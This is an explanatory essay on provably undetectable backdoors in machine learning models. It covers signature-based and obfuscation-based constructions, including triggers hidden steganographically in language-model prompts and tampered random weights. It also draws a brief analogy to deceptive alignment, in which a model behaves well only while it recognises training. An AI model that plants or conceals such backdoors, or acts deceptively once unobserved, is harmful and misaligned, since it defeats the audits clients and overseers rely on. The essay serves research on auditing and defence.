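# Undetectable backdoors and the limits of what interpretability can guarantee

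## Backdoors, clean models and what undetectable means

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden change that makes the model behave differently on secretly chosen inputs and normally on all others. A trigger is an input that activates the backdoor, or a pattern, such as a rare word, that activates it wherever it appears. For years, research on backdoors was mostly empirical. One group would plant a backdoor, another would publish a detector, and a third would plant a backdoor that the detector missed. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) instead used definitions from cryptography to prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient procedure can detect. Later theorems extend the result to other networks and other meanings of "detect". How much these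 results limit what people can learn by examining a trained network depends on how "undetectable" is defined.

In the 2022 paper's example, a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier to a company named Snoogle. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and returns a decision to approve or refuse. The bank can hold back some applications whose correct outcome it knows, run the classifier on them and count the errors. This test is easy to run and makes it difficult for Snoogle to pass off an inaccurate classifier as an accurate one. But the test samples only ordinary applications. If one application in a billion would set off a backdoor, a test on 10,000 applications has about one chance in 100,000 of including one. Snoogle knows how to make such applications on purpose. It can sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells a customer which few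 bits of the form to change, perhaps the last digits of the requested amount, so that the bank's classifier approves the loan.

### Train, Backdoor and Activate

Goldwasser and colleagues describe the situation with three algorithms, all of which may use random numbers.

- Train is the honest procedure. It receives labelled examples from the data distribution (for the bank, applications with their correct outcomes) and a number n, the security parameter. It returns a classifier h that maps every input to +1 or −1. This h is a clean model.
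- Backdoor is the procedure that a dishonest supplier runs in place of Train. It receives the same things and returns a classifier h̃, which goes to the client, together with a backdoor key, which the supplier keeps.
- Activate receives an input x and the backdoor key, and returns a new input x′. The new input must lie within a fixed small distance of x, and the backdoored classifier must give it the opposite label: h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

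Activate is the profile-cleaning service. In a second version of the definition, for models that output a number between −1 and 1, the key holder also chooses an output, and the model's output on x′ must be close to it. The security parameter n is roughly like key length in encryption, in that a larger n should make the backdoor harder to find. In practice the inputs need to be longer than n bits, so a form with very few fields would limit how well anyone could hide such a backdoor.

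A backdoor as described so far can be easy to notice. For example, a supplier could add a line of code that approves every request ending in 37, and anyone who read the code would see it. For a backdoor to be undetectable, what Backdoor returns to the client must also look like what Train returns.

### Distinguishers and their advantage

Cryptographers make "look like" exact by means of a game. A referee tosses a coin, runs either Train or Backdoor according to the result, and hands over the model without the key. The player who receives it is a distinguisher, meaning any procedure that tries to tell a backdoored model from a clean one, and it answers "backdoored" or "clean". The advantage of a distinguisher A is the gap between how often it answers "backdoored" when that is true and how often it does so when that is false:

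advantage = | Pr[A(h̃) = "backdoored"] − Pr[A(h) = "backdoored"] |

A distinguisher that gives the same answer every time has advantage 0, and one that never errs has advantage 1. The rate of right answers is at most one half plus half the advantage, so a distinguisher that is right 50.1% of the time has an advantage of 0.002. That is worthless to a bank judging one classifier, but it could help someone who can obtain 250,000 models made in the same way by the same supplier. If those models were all backdoored, the distinguisher would be expected to answer "backdoored" about 500 more times than it would for the same number of clean models. If clean models draw that answer about half the time, the count would typically vary by about 250 by chance, so the surplus would begin to stand out.

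For this reason the definition allows only a negligible advantage, one that falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p once n is large enough. An advantage of 1/2ⁿ is negligible, and at n = 100 it is already below 10⁻³⁰. An advantage of 1/n¹⁰ is not negligible, nor is one that stays at 0.002 as n grows.

The definition also requires the distinguisher to be efficient, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n. At n = 100, a procedure that takes n³ steps finishes after a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps would run for about 40 trillion years on a machine doing a billion steps a second. When every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage, the two sources of models are computationally indistinguishable, and the backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train.

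The bank's accuracy test is itself an efficient distinguisher, so an undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably lower the classifier's accuracy, and its triggers must be vanishingly rare among ordinary inputs. A good score on held-out applications is therefore no evidence against such a backdoor, because a backdoored classifier would score well whenever an honestly trained one would.

In the theorems, telling the two sources apart is hard because it would require solving problems that cryptographers already believe to be hard. The most basic ingredient is a one-way function, which anyone can compute quickly but no efficient procedure can run backwards on a random output, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is the familiar candidate, since multiplication is easy and nobody knows a fast way to recover the factors on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that one-way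 functions exist, but Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains that practically all of cryptography would fail without them. The weakest of the 2022 results assumes only that they exist, while the others assume that certain more specific problems are hard. Every theorem is therefore conditional, and a general method for detecting the backdoor would also break the assumption.

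### Black-box, white-box and statistical undetectability

The strength of an undetectability claim depends on what the distinguisher is allowed to see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient distinguisher can tell the backdoored model from a clean one by choosing inputs and observing outputs. A client has only this kind of evidence if they use the model through an interface, or have the file but never inspect the weights. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient distinguisher can tell the models apart even with their full descriptions, including every weight. In the 2022 results, the distinguisher is also allowed the training data.

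White-box undetectability is the stronger of these two guarantees because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, an auditor who holds the weights can check everything that an auditor limited to queries can. The first construction in the 2022 paper adds a check for a digital signature to an existing classifier. No efficient auditor can detect this backdoor through queries alone, but someone who reads the network may easily see it.

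Statistical undetectability puts no limit on the distinguisher's computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) defines it using the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and backdoored models, with all the weights visible. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if this distance shrinks towards zero as the networks grow. The distance is 0 when two distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap, and it equals the largest advantage any distinguisher could reach with unlimited time. The paper's backdoor lets the holder of the key change any input a great deal while barely changing the output, rather than flip a decision.

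Shrinking towards zero is a looser demand than being negligible. In their construction the first layer of the network compresses n input numbers into m, and the distance is at most about √(m/n), leaving aside constants and logarithms. Bogdanov and colleagues also exhibit an efficient test that comes close to this limit. For a layer that compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, the formula gives 0.1, which is small comfort to an auditor but enormous by the standards of cryptography. So the statistical notion is not simply a higher rung on the same ladder. It holds against unlimited computation, and it tolerates a small advantage that the 2022 definition forbids. (The 2022 paper also mentions "statistic-access" undetectability, which is a much weaker idea despite the name: there the distinguisher sees only averages, such as the error rate.)

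### Claims about distributions of models

All three notions compare the distribution of models that Train produces with the distribution that Backdoor produces, so none of them is a property of a single network. The same weights could have come from an honest supplier or a dishonest one, just as a fair die and a loaded die can both land on six. The question of whether a given network contains an undetectable backdoor is therefore incomplete until someone names the honest training procedure to compare it with.

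Clean networks of the type that Bogdanov and colleagues study also contain pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. An auditor with unlimited time could find such a pair in the backdoored network, but the same search would succeed on a clean one, so the auditor still could not tell which network was backdoored. The dishonest supplier differs from everyone else in knowing one of these pairs in advance, and that knowledge is not in the weights.

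The need for a comparison also limits where the theorems apply. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box results of 2022 concern networks with random weights from a known distribution, which gives the auditor a natural null hypothesis. A particular pre-trained model has one fixed set of weights, and nobody can write down the distribution behind it. An auditor with a trusted copy of the clean weights could detect any change by comparing the two files, but the definition doesn't give the distinguisher such a copy.

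The claims are also asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as n grows without limit and give no figure for a network of a particular size. To judge how hard a backdoor would be to detect in an actual loan classifier, one would have to fix n and estimate how long the best known attack takes at that value, as cryptographers do when they recommend key lengths.

### Detecting, eliciting, recognising and removing

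"Finding a backdoor" can mean several different tasks, and a proof that one is infeasible may not rule out the others. The undetectability theorems concern the static audit, in which the bank has the finished classifier but no particular suspicious application, and must decide whether the classifier contains a backdoor.

Eliciting a backdoor means producing an input that triggers it. If clean models have no such inputs, anyone who could efficiently find a trigger could also tell the backdoored model from a clean one, so an undetectable backdoor cannot be efficiently elicited. However, a backdoor that cannot be efficiently elicited may still be detectable. With the signature construction, someone reading the network may well see that something is wrong, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient procedure can find a trigger without the key, even given the network's full description.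 Undetectability also does not guarantee that elicitation is hard when clean models already have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. Bogdanov and colleagues report that in one of the 2022 white-box constructions, an efficient attacker without the key can outdo the key's holder at producing adversarial examples. Such an attacker has found a weakness in the classifier but still does not know whether anyone planted one.

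In run-time detection, the defender receives an input and decides whether it is a trigger. For the bank, this means checking one loan application whose last digits a customer may have altered on Snoogle's advice. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies this task because the 2022 theorems rule out static detection. The defender is better placed here because an attacker has to reveal a trigger to use the backdoor.

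Mitigation means making a backdoor ineffective, whether or not anyone has detected it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is sometimes possible for undetectable backdoors. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, compared the idea to hand sanitiser, since people can clean their hands without knowing that they are dirty.

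Some authors add another task, reconstructing the whole rule that separates triggers from other inputs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves results only about this task, for backdoors that an attacker plants through the labels of corrupted training examples. It explicitly distinguishes this task from detecting, eliciting and removing.

### Average-case explanations and worst-case guarantees

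Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Some methods estimate which parts of an input most influenced a decision. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which internal components carry out which steps of the computation. If it succeeded fully, an auditor could read a model roughly as a programmer reads code, and might reasonably hope to see a planted mechanism.

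One way to judge such an explanation is to draw inputs from some distribution and compare what the explanation predicts with what the network does. An explanation that does well on this test is an average-case explanation. Suppose an analyst finds that income and requested amount alone predict the loan classifier's decision on 99.99% of real applications. That explanation is excellent by this measure, but it leaves a hundred in every million applications unexplained, and those might be borderline cases or Snoogle's customers.

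By contrast, a single exception, however rare, refutes the statement that the classifier refuses everyone who asks for more than ten times their income. A proof of that statement would be a worst-case guarantee, a claim that holds for every input in a stated set. In *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture at MIT, Vafa (2026) draws the same distinction for accuracy, noting that a low error rate describes average performance but not performance on the particular inputs an attacker cares about. Clients can easily check average properties after training, but they usually have no comparable way to confirm worst-case ones.

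The same gap worries people who don't expect a dishonest supplier. Hilton (2024), in ARC's *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, observes that current training methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, are good at improving average behaviour on the training distribution but give no good worst-case guarantees. He is concerned about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it recognises training, and badly once it sees signs that training is over. He treats those signs as triggers and the training process as the adversary, but concedes that ordinary training is not an adversary in the sense the theorems assume.

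## Backdoors that testing cannot find: digital signatures and obfuscated networks

Suppose the bank can test its loan classifier as often as it likes. To hide a backdoor from it, Snoogle needs a condition that ordinary applications almost never meet and the bank cannot meet on purpose, but that Snoogle can meet by changing a few details of any form. Goldwasser and colleagues build this condition from a digital signature. They begin with a simpler version that uses no cryptography.

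### The checksum backdoor

A checksum is a short value calculated from a longer input, like the last digit of a payment card number, which lets a computer catch most typing mistakes. To build the simple backdoor, an attacker takes any network N and adds a small second network beside it that reads the same input and tests a checksum. If the test fails, a switch at the end outputs N's answer. If it succeeds, the switch instead outputs a label determined by the sign of one chosen input number.

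Suppose the input is a long list of positive and negative numbers. Snoogle divides the list into n groups and picks a secret string v of n random bits. In each group, the added network counts the numbers that are zero or above and records a 1 if the count is odd and a 0 if it is even. The test succeeds only if all n results match the bits of v. For any given input, the chance of this is 2⁻ⁿ over the random choice of v. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest an n of about 2,048, for inputs much longer than that, so an ordinary application will almost certainly never pass by accident.

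Snoogle can make any application pass by flipping the sign of one number in each group that gives the wrong result, which changes that group's count by one. This takes at most n flips, and Snoogle may have to change one more number to set the label. The bank doesn't know v, so it can only guess, and each failed test rules out just one of the 2ⁿ possible strings. The checksum version is therefore already enough to defeat testing by queries, and it needs no unproven assumption.

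It fails once the bank has any other evidence. Anyone who reads the network can find v in it and make triggers. A customer who buys one cleaned profile, and knows how Snoogle divided the list into groups, can calculate v from that profile and start a competing service. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor replicable, and they use digital signatures to build a non-replicable one.

### Digital signatures and the signature backdoor

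A digital signature scheme lets one person sign messages so that anyone can check the signatures but nobody else can produce them. A key-generation algorithm produces a secret signing key and a public verification key. The signing algorithm uses the signing key to compute a signature, a string of bits, for a message. The verification algorithm takes a message, a signature and the verification key, and accepts or rejects. Phones use such schemes to check that software updates come from the manufacturer. Every phone contains the verification key, but someone who takes a phone apart does not learn how to sign updates.

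A signature scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient attacker has only a negligible probability of producing a forgery. The attacker holds the verification key and may ask the signer for signatures on as many messages as time allows. A forgery is a message and a valid signature that the signer did not supply as a pair. Strongly unforgeable schemes exist if one-way functions do, so the signature backdoor needs only the weakest assumption in the 2022 paper.

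To plant the backdoor, Snoogle trains a classifier h honestly. It then treats every input, written as a string of bits, as three pieces: a message w, a single bit y, and a stretch σ of n bits, just long enough for a signature. The backdoored classifier h̃ follows this rule:

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

In an ordinary application, the last n bits are not a valid signature, so verification fails and the network returns h's usual output. To make a trigger, Snoogle leaves w unchanged, sets y to 0 for approval or 1 for refusal, signs w and y together, and replaces σ with the signature. This changes at most n + 1 bits. If those are the least significant bits on the form, the changes look like differences of a few pennies or rounding. The backdoor key is the signing key, and the network contains only the verification key.

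Real signatures are short enough to fit in large inputs. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the backdoor for image classifiers and hid the message and signature in the lowest bits of the pixel values. An Ed25519 signature takes 512 bits, which fits into a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, since such an image has 3,072 values. A signature in Dilithium2, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, takes about 19,000 bits and needs a larger image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their classifier scored 80.11% both before and after they added the backdoor. On images with a valid signature in the right place, the backdoored classifier scored 1.03%.

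The check was also slow. With Dilithium2 and the smallest of the three networks, decoding the message and signature took up to 25.8 times longer than classifying the image. The ratio was lower for the larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect better engineering to reduce the delay. Black-box undetectability concerns only a model's answers, so a client who also timed them would have evidence that the theorem does not cover.

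### Why finding a trigger would mean forging a signature

The classifiers h̃ and h give the same answer on every input that contains no valid signature. A tester can therefore tell them apart only by submitting an input that contains one, which requires producing a valid signature without the signing key.

The proof turns this observation into a way to forge signatures. Suppose an efficient tester could find triggers with noticeable probability. A forger with only the verification key could train an ordinary classifier, attach the verification check to it, and run the tester on the result. Any trigger the tester found would contain a valid signature, which the forger could copy. Since no efficient forger can succeed with more than negligible probability, no efficient tester can either.

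The argument also works if the tester has the weights. The forger built the whole network from public information and can hand all of it over, so the weights don't help the tester sign anything. The argument therefore applies not only to accuracy tests but also to automated searches that use a network's internal activations, or its gradients (the rates at which its output changes as the input changes), to move step by step towards a bad input. Any such search that runs in polynomial time has only a negligible chance of finding a trigger.

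### Non-replicability

One leaked trigger could expose the whole checksum backdoor, but with signatures, someone can collect many triggers and still be unable to make another. Many classifiers have natural adversarial examples that anyone can find, so Goldwasser and colleagues require only that seeing the triggers gives an observer no more than a negligible advantage in finding new adversarial examples.

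The definition of non-replicability compares two attackers. One receives the backdoored classifier and can request triggers for inputs of their choice. The other receives only the classifier. Each must produce two inputs that are close together but receive different labels. The first attacker may not use a supplied trigger as the altered input, since they could otherwise pair it with some neighbouring input and claim it as new. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker of the first kind, there is an efficient attacker of the second kind who does almost as well.

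To prove that the signature backdoor has this property, Goldwasser and colleagues show how the second attacker can imitate the first. The second attacker generates new signing and verification keys and swaps the new verification key into the network. The matching signing key lets them create all the triggers that the first attacker would have requested and run the first attacker's method on them. Any new pair the method produces cannot depend on a fresh valid signature, since that would be a forgery. The pair must therefore be a natural weakness of h, so it also works on the original network.

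So if the bank catches one customer with a cleaned profile, it has proof of the backdoor but no further triggers to help study it.

### What a reader of the weights can see

None of this hides the check itself, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) says the check is easy to discover by inspecting the weights. In the version Ngo and colleagues built, the check is a separate block of code outside the neural network.

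A supplier could make the backdoor less conspicuous by using a signature scheme based on lattices. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and some problems about them are believed to be hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the check for such a scheme fits into a network only four layers deep, so adding it to a deeper network needs no extra layers. They expect the backdoored network to look more like a naturally trained one, but they could not prove that the backdoor is undetectable.

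An auditor who recognises the check can remove it and keep h without ever seeing the backdoor activate. The signature theorem therefore limits what anyone can learn by trying inputs, even when they use the weights to guide the search, but not what they can learn by understanding the network. If anything, it is an argument for interpretability, since reading the network may reveal the backdoor even when every search for a bad input fails.

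Draguns and colleagues (2024) plant backdoors in transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. As *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* reports, no polynomially bounded adversary can elicit these backdoors, even with white-box access. A model could therefore contain a backdoor and still pass every feasible attempt at red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model with many inputs to see whether it misbehaves. But a proof about elicitation does not establish white-box undetectability, because the weights might still look different from those of a clean transformer.

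### Networks that gradient descent leaves unchanged

A client who cannot find a backdoor might try to remove it by training the classifier a little further on their own data. This training normally uses gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of the network's errors. Each adjustment is proportional to the gradient, so if the gradient is zero for every weight, the weights do not change. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a network persistent.

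"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that any network N can be turned into a network N′ that gives the same output on every input and is persistent for every loss function. N′ has one extra layer and is larger only by a constant factor. It runs three copies of N side by side and outputs their majority vote. Changing one weight inside a copy can alter only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. The final majority gate also tolerates small changes. Its threshold is 3/2, but because the three copies always agree, any threshold between 0 and 3 would give the same result. So no small change to a single weight affects the output on any input, and every component of the gradient is zero.

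This is weaker than it sounds. The proof assumes units that output exactly 0 or 1. The output of such a network changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere even without the copies, which is why people rarely train these networks by plain gradient descent. The proof also covers only changes to one weight at a time, not a client who adds noise to all the weights at once, or one who notices the three identical copies and deletes two. It also doesn't cover the penalty that many training recipes put on large weights regardless of what the network outputs.

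The signature backdoor survives further training for a simpler reason. The client's data contain no valid signatures, so the check rejects every input. If the check ends in a ReLU, a common unit that outputs zero for negative inputs, its output stays flat at zero throughout. No gradient then reaches the weights inside the check, so they stay as Snoogle set them. This explanation applies to networks much closer to those in use.

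### Indistinguishability obfuscation

People can read the signature backdoor, which is its weakness, so Snoogle might try to make the network unreadable. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it computes the same function but its code reveals as little as possible. Ideally, the code would reveal only what one could learn by running the program. In 2001 Barak and colleagues showed that no method can achieve this ideal for every program, and proposed a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO.

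An indistinguishability obfuscator takes a Boolean circuit, which is a program written out as AND, OR and NOT gates, and returns another circuit with the same output on every input. Its guarantee concerns pairs of circuits. If two circuits have the same size and agree on every input, no efficient procedure can tell an obfuscation of the first from an obfuscation of the second. For example, one circuit might test whether a number is even by checking its last bit, and another by dividing it by two and checking the remainder. Once someone has brought the two to the same size and obfuscated them, nobody can feasibly tell which method is inside. In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed iO from assumptions that cryptographers regard as well founded. (Christiano and colleagues use iO for a different purpose, a theorem about run-time detection.)

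Obfuscating the signature backdoor does not give Snoogle a proof of white-box undetectability. Goldwasser and colleagues considered this route and judged the guarantees of iO too weak. iO's guarantee applies only to circuits that agree on every input, whereas h̃ and h can disagree on any input with a valid signature, even though nobody without the key can find such an input.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by changing both the backdoor and the honest procedure. In the paper's "honest obfuscated pipeline", a developer trains a network by any method, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest supplier does the same but inserts a backdoor into the circuit just before obfuscating it.

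The new backdoor uses a pseudorandom generator (PRG), a function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string no efficient procedure can distinguish from a truly random one. Here it turns λ bits into 2λ bits, where λ is a security parameter. Snoogle picks a secret seed s, computes r = PRG(s), and writes r into the circuit. The backdoored circuit, C_r, applies PRG to λ designated bits of the input and compares the result with r. If they match, it outputs what Snoogle wants. Otherwise it outputs what the honest circuit, C, would.

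### The proof as a chain of steps

Kalavasis and colleagues must show that no efficient procedure can tell an obfuscation of C_r from an obfuscation of C. They do this by moving from one to the other through an intermediate circuit that is used only in the proof.

1. The chain begins with the model that Snoogle delivers, an obfuscation of C_r with r = PRG(s).
2. Replace r with a truly random string of 2λ bits. No efficient distinguisher can notice the difference. If one could, anybody could use it to recognise the generator's outputs: take a string, build the circuit around it, obfuscate the circuit, and ask the distinguisher. The security of the generator rules this out.
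3. The backdoor in this new circuit is almost certainly dead. There are only 2^λ seeds but 2^(2λ) strings, so the chance that any seed produces the random string is at most 2^(−λ). At λ = 128 that is about 3 in 10³⁹. In every other case no input can pass the comparison, and the circuit computes exactly the same function as C.
4. Replace the circuit with C. The two agree on every input, so the guarantee of iO applies, and no efficient distinguisher can notice this replacement either.

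A distinguisher's advantage in telling the two ends of the chain apart is at most the sum of its advantages at each step, plus the probability that the random string has a seed. Each of these terms is negligible, so their sum is too.

The generator matters because its output could plausibly be a random string that no seed produces. An ordinary password would not work, because a circuit with a password always has an input that unlocks it, so the chain could not include a dead circuit. Kalavasis and colleagues also explain why a hard logical puzzle could not replace the generator. For any particular puzzle that has a solution, there is a simple distinguisher that has the solution written into it and only needs to check it. The proof needs a problem that is hard for randomly chosen instances, as breaking a generator is, and not just in the worst case.

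With the seed alone, the backdoor is replicable, because a customer who sees the seed in one trigger can copy it into any other application. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore also require a valid signature on the rest of the input. The earlier chain of argument still holds, because if the comparison never succeeds, the backdoor never activates, whatever the signature check does. The backdoor is then both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues had asked whether a backdoor could have both properties under natural training procedures. How far this construction answers their question depends on whether a pipeline that ends in an obfuscator counts as natural.

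The guarantee of iO covers only circuits of equal size, and C_r is larger than C because it contains the extra check. In proofs of this kind, cryptographers usually pad the smaller circuit with gates that do nothing. Kalavasis and colleagues' pipeline includes padding for the circuit's output but no step that equalises the number of gates. For the theorem to hold as stated, honest developers would have to pad their circuits to match the size of a backdoored one.

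Converting between networks and circuits introduces small errors. The circuit reads each input number only to a fixed number of binary digits. The leading digits form the message that Snoogle signs, and the trailing ones hold the seed and the signature. Changing only the digits after the tenth moves a number between 0 and 1 by less than a thousandth. When the circuit is converted back, the network has to recover these digits from ordinary numbers. It cannot do this perfectly because its output varies continuously, while binary digits jump between 0 and 1. The construction therefore evaluates the circuit at many slightly shifted copies of the input and takes the median, so a few misread copies do no harm.

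### Language models and hidden messages

Text has no trailing digits to alter, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another. They assume a pair of functions, one that hides a string of bits in a prompt and one that recovers it. In their illustration, a correctly spelt word stands for 0 and a common misspelling stands for 1. The delivered network contains an honest language model and a malicious one, and it switches to the malicious one when the hidden string passes the generator test. The proof is the same as before, with an obfuscated honest language model as the clean model. However, they leave out the signature because text has no obvious part to set aside for it, so anyone who recovers the seed from one trigger can reuse it. They also don't construct a hiding function, and the misspelling example would work poorly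 as one. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need a prompt of at least 128 words, with about half of them misspelt. To meet the size condition, an honest developer would also have to pad their circuit by roughly the size of a second language model.

### Would honest developers obfuscate their models?

The theorem compares Snoogle's network with networks that honest developers have also obfuscated. If honest developers don't obfuscate their networks, a bank that receives an obfuscated one can tell at once that it is unusual, whether or not it contains a backdoor.

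Goldwasser and colleagues had raised this objection to 2021 work by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, who used obfuscation to build models that fit their training data and get everything else wrong, yet appear to generalise well. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that these models are not undetectable in their sense, because an obfuscated program does not look like the output of a natural training algorithm. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid the objection by making the obfuscator part of Train, the honest training procedure. The definition permits this because undetectability is always relative to some honest procedure, but in practice an obfuscated network would still look different from a naturally trained one.

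They give several reasons why a developer might want to obfuscate a model. Obfuscation would make the model's design harder to copy, and it could protect sensitive training data that people might otherwise extract from the weights. A company could also let customers run the model on their own machines without revealing more about it than its answers do, which would save the company the cost of answering every query. They compare this with Microsoft distributing Office as compiled code without the source.

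These reasons for wanting obfuscation are not evidence that anyone applies it to neural networks in this form. Compiled code is harder to read than source code, but it has no guarantee like iO's, so the proof would not apply to it. Developers who want secrecy can more easily keep the weights and sell access to the model, as Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge many already do. The client can then only make queries, and the signature backdoor is enough. Developers who do release weights often want other people to study or adapt them, which obfuscation would hinder. Kalavasis and colleagues count it as an advantage that obfuscation can stop others from reusing parts of a network for new tasks. The theorem therefore matters mainly for a client who insists on receiving the weights but accepts weights that nobody can read.

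The clean model in the comparison is already unreadable by design, so an auditor would struggle to explain it even if the supplier were honest. The theorem therefore does not show that a backdoor can be hidden in a network that people could otherwise understand. The bank still has a good reason to refuse obfuscated networks, because no efficient inspection of the delivered network can rule out a backdoor of this kind.

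The computation required is a further obstacle. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the obfuscated constructions as inefficient in concrete terms and far from practical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* also calls iO impractical. The theorem guarantees a running time polynomial in the circuit size and the security parameters, but that can still be far too long for practical use. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes over a thousand gates, so converting a network that performs a billion multiplications per input would produce a circuit of more than a trillion gates, even before obfuscation.

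Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. They ask whether practical, heuristic obfuscators could replace iO, and whether weaker cryptography would be enough. A supplier who used a heuristic obfuscator might well produce a backdoor that is hard to find, but the proof would no longer apply, and attackers and defenders would again compete to hide and detect backdoors. The white-box backdoors of 2022 need no obfuscator, but they apply only to networks with random features.

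## Backdoors that reading the weights cannot find: tampered randomness

Some training procedures fill part of a network with random numbers and never adjust them. Goldwasser and colleagues hide a backdoor in those numbers. Snoogle runs the procedure the bank asked for, on the bank's own data, and tampers only with the random number generator. The backdoor is white-box undetectable, even if the bank sees every random number Snoogle used. A proof that Snoogle followed the procedure would not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers.

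### Random Fourier Features

In 2007 Rahimi and Recht introduced Random Fourier Features as a cheap substitute for kernel methods, which classify a new input by its similarity to the training examples. The network has one hidden layer, and each unit in it computes a feature of the input x:

φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

Here x is a list of d numbers, g is a list of d random weights, and b is a random number between 0 and 1. The inner product ⟨g, x⟩ multiplies the matching entries of g and x and adds the results. Each feature is a wave across the space of possible inputs. The weights g set the wave's direction and how close together its crests are, and b sets where the crests fall.

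The training procedure draws every entry of g from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and leaves g and b alone afterwards. It then learns one output weight w for each of the m features. The finished classifier is

h(x) = sgn(w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x))

where sgn gives +1 for a positive sum and −1 for a negative one. The client can use any method for fitting a linear classifier to learn the output weights. The backdoor works with all of them, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples.

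### Flipping every cosine at once

Snoogle begins by choosing a secret list of d numbers, the backdoor key, in which only k entries differ from zero. It then draws the weights so that, for every feature, ⟨g, key⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half, such as 3.5 or −0.5. To turn an input into a trigger, it adds the key. Each feature then becomes

cos(2π(⟨g, x + key⟩ + b)) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + 2π⟨g, key⟩) = −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

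The inner product splits into a part for x and a part for the key, which gives the middle expression. The key's part adds a whole number of full turns plus a half turn to the angle. Full turns leave a cosine unchanged, and a half turn reverses its sign. Since every feature changes sign, their weighted sum does too, whatever the output weights are. The decision therefore flips, even though Snoogle did not influence how the client's method learned those weights.

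In a small example, each input is two numbers and there are three features. The input is x = (1, 0) and the key is (1, 2), so the trigger is (2, 2).

| Weights g | b | ⟨g, key⟩ | Feature at x | Feature at x + key | Output weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.81 | −0.81 | 1 |
| (−1.1, 0.3) | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 2 |
| (0.7, 0.9) | 0.75 | 2.5 | −0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |

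In the top row, ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and the cosine of 1.1 turns is 0.81. At the trigger, x + key, the expression is 2.0 + 0.6 = 2.6, and the cosine of 2.6 turns is −0.81. The weighted sum at x is 0.81 − 0.62 − 0.95 = −0.76, so the classifier refuses the loan. At x + key the sum is +0.76, so the classifier approves it.

An untampered generator would not have produced weights that fit the key so well. With (0.5, 0.3) in the top row, for example, ⟨g, key⟩ would be 1.1, and adding the key would move that feature from 0.81 to 0.31. In a clean network, adding the key shifts the angle in each cosine by a different, unrelated amount, so the sum changes unpredictably.

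In the actual construction, ⟨g, key⟩ is only close to a whole number plus one half, so each feature changes sign with a small error. An input whose weighted sum is almost zero might then keep its label. Goldwasser and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the sum is never too close to zero on valid inputs. They point out that inputs so near the boundary are easy to flip anyway with the usual methods for finding adversarial examples.

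Under the theorem, Snoogle can set k = d^(1/c) for any fixed whole number c, and the key then has length 2√k. For an input of 10,000 numbers, Snoogle might choose k = 100, which gives a key of length 20 that changes 100 of the input's entries by about 2 each. Whether a client would notice depends on the scale of the inputs. Snoogle cannot make k as small as it likes, because the proof relies on a lattice problem in k dimensions, which is easy to solve when k is small.

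### Gaussian pancakes and Continuous Learning With Errors

The backdoored weight vectors gather in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of the key, with gaps that a clean network would fill. They spread out exactly as clean ones do at right angles to that direction. Cryptographers call this distribution Gaussian pancakes. With k = 100, the layers are 0.05 apart, while the standard deviation along the key's direction is 1. Anyone who knew the direction would see the layers at once, but they blur together from an angle only three degrees off. An auditor without the key has to find the right direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

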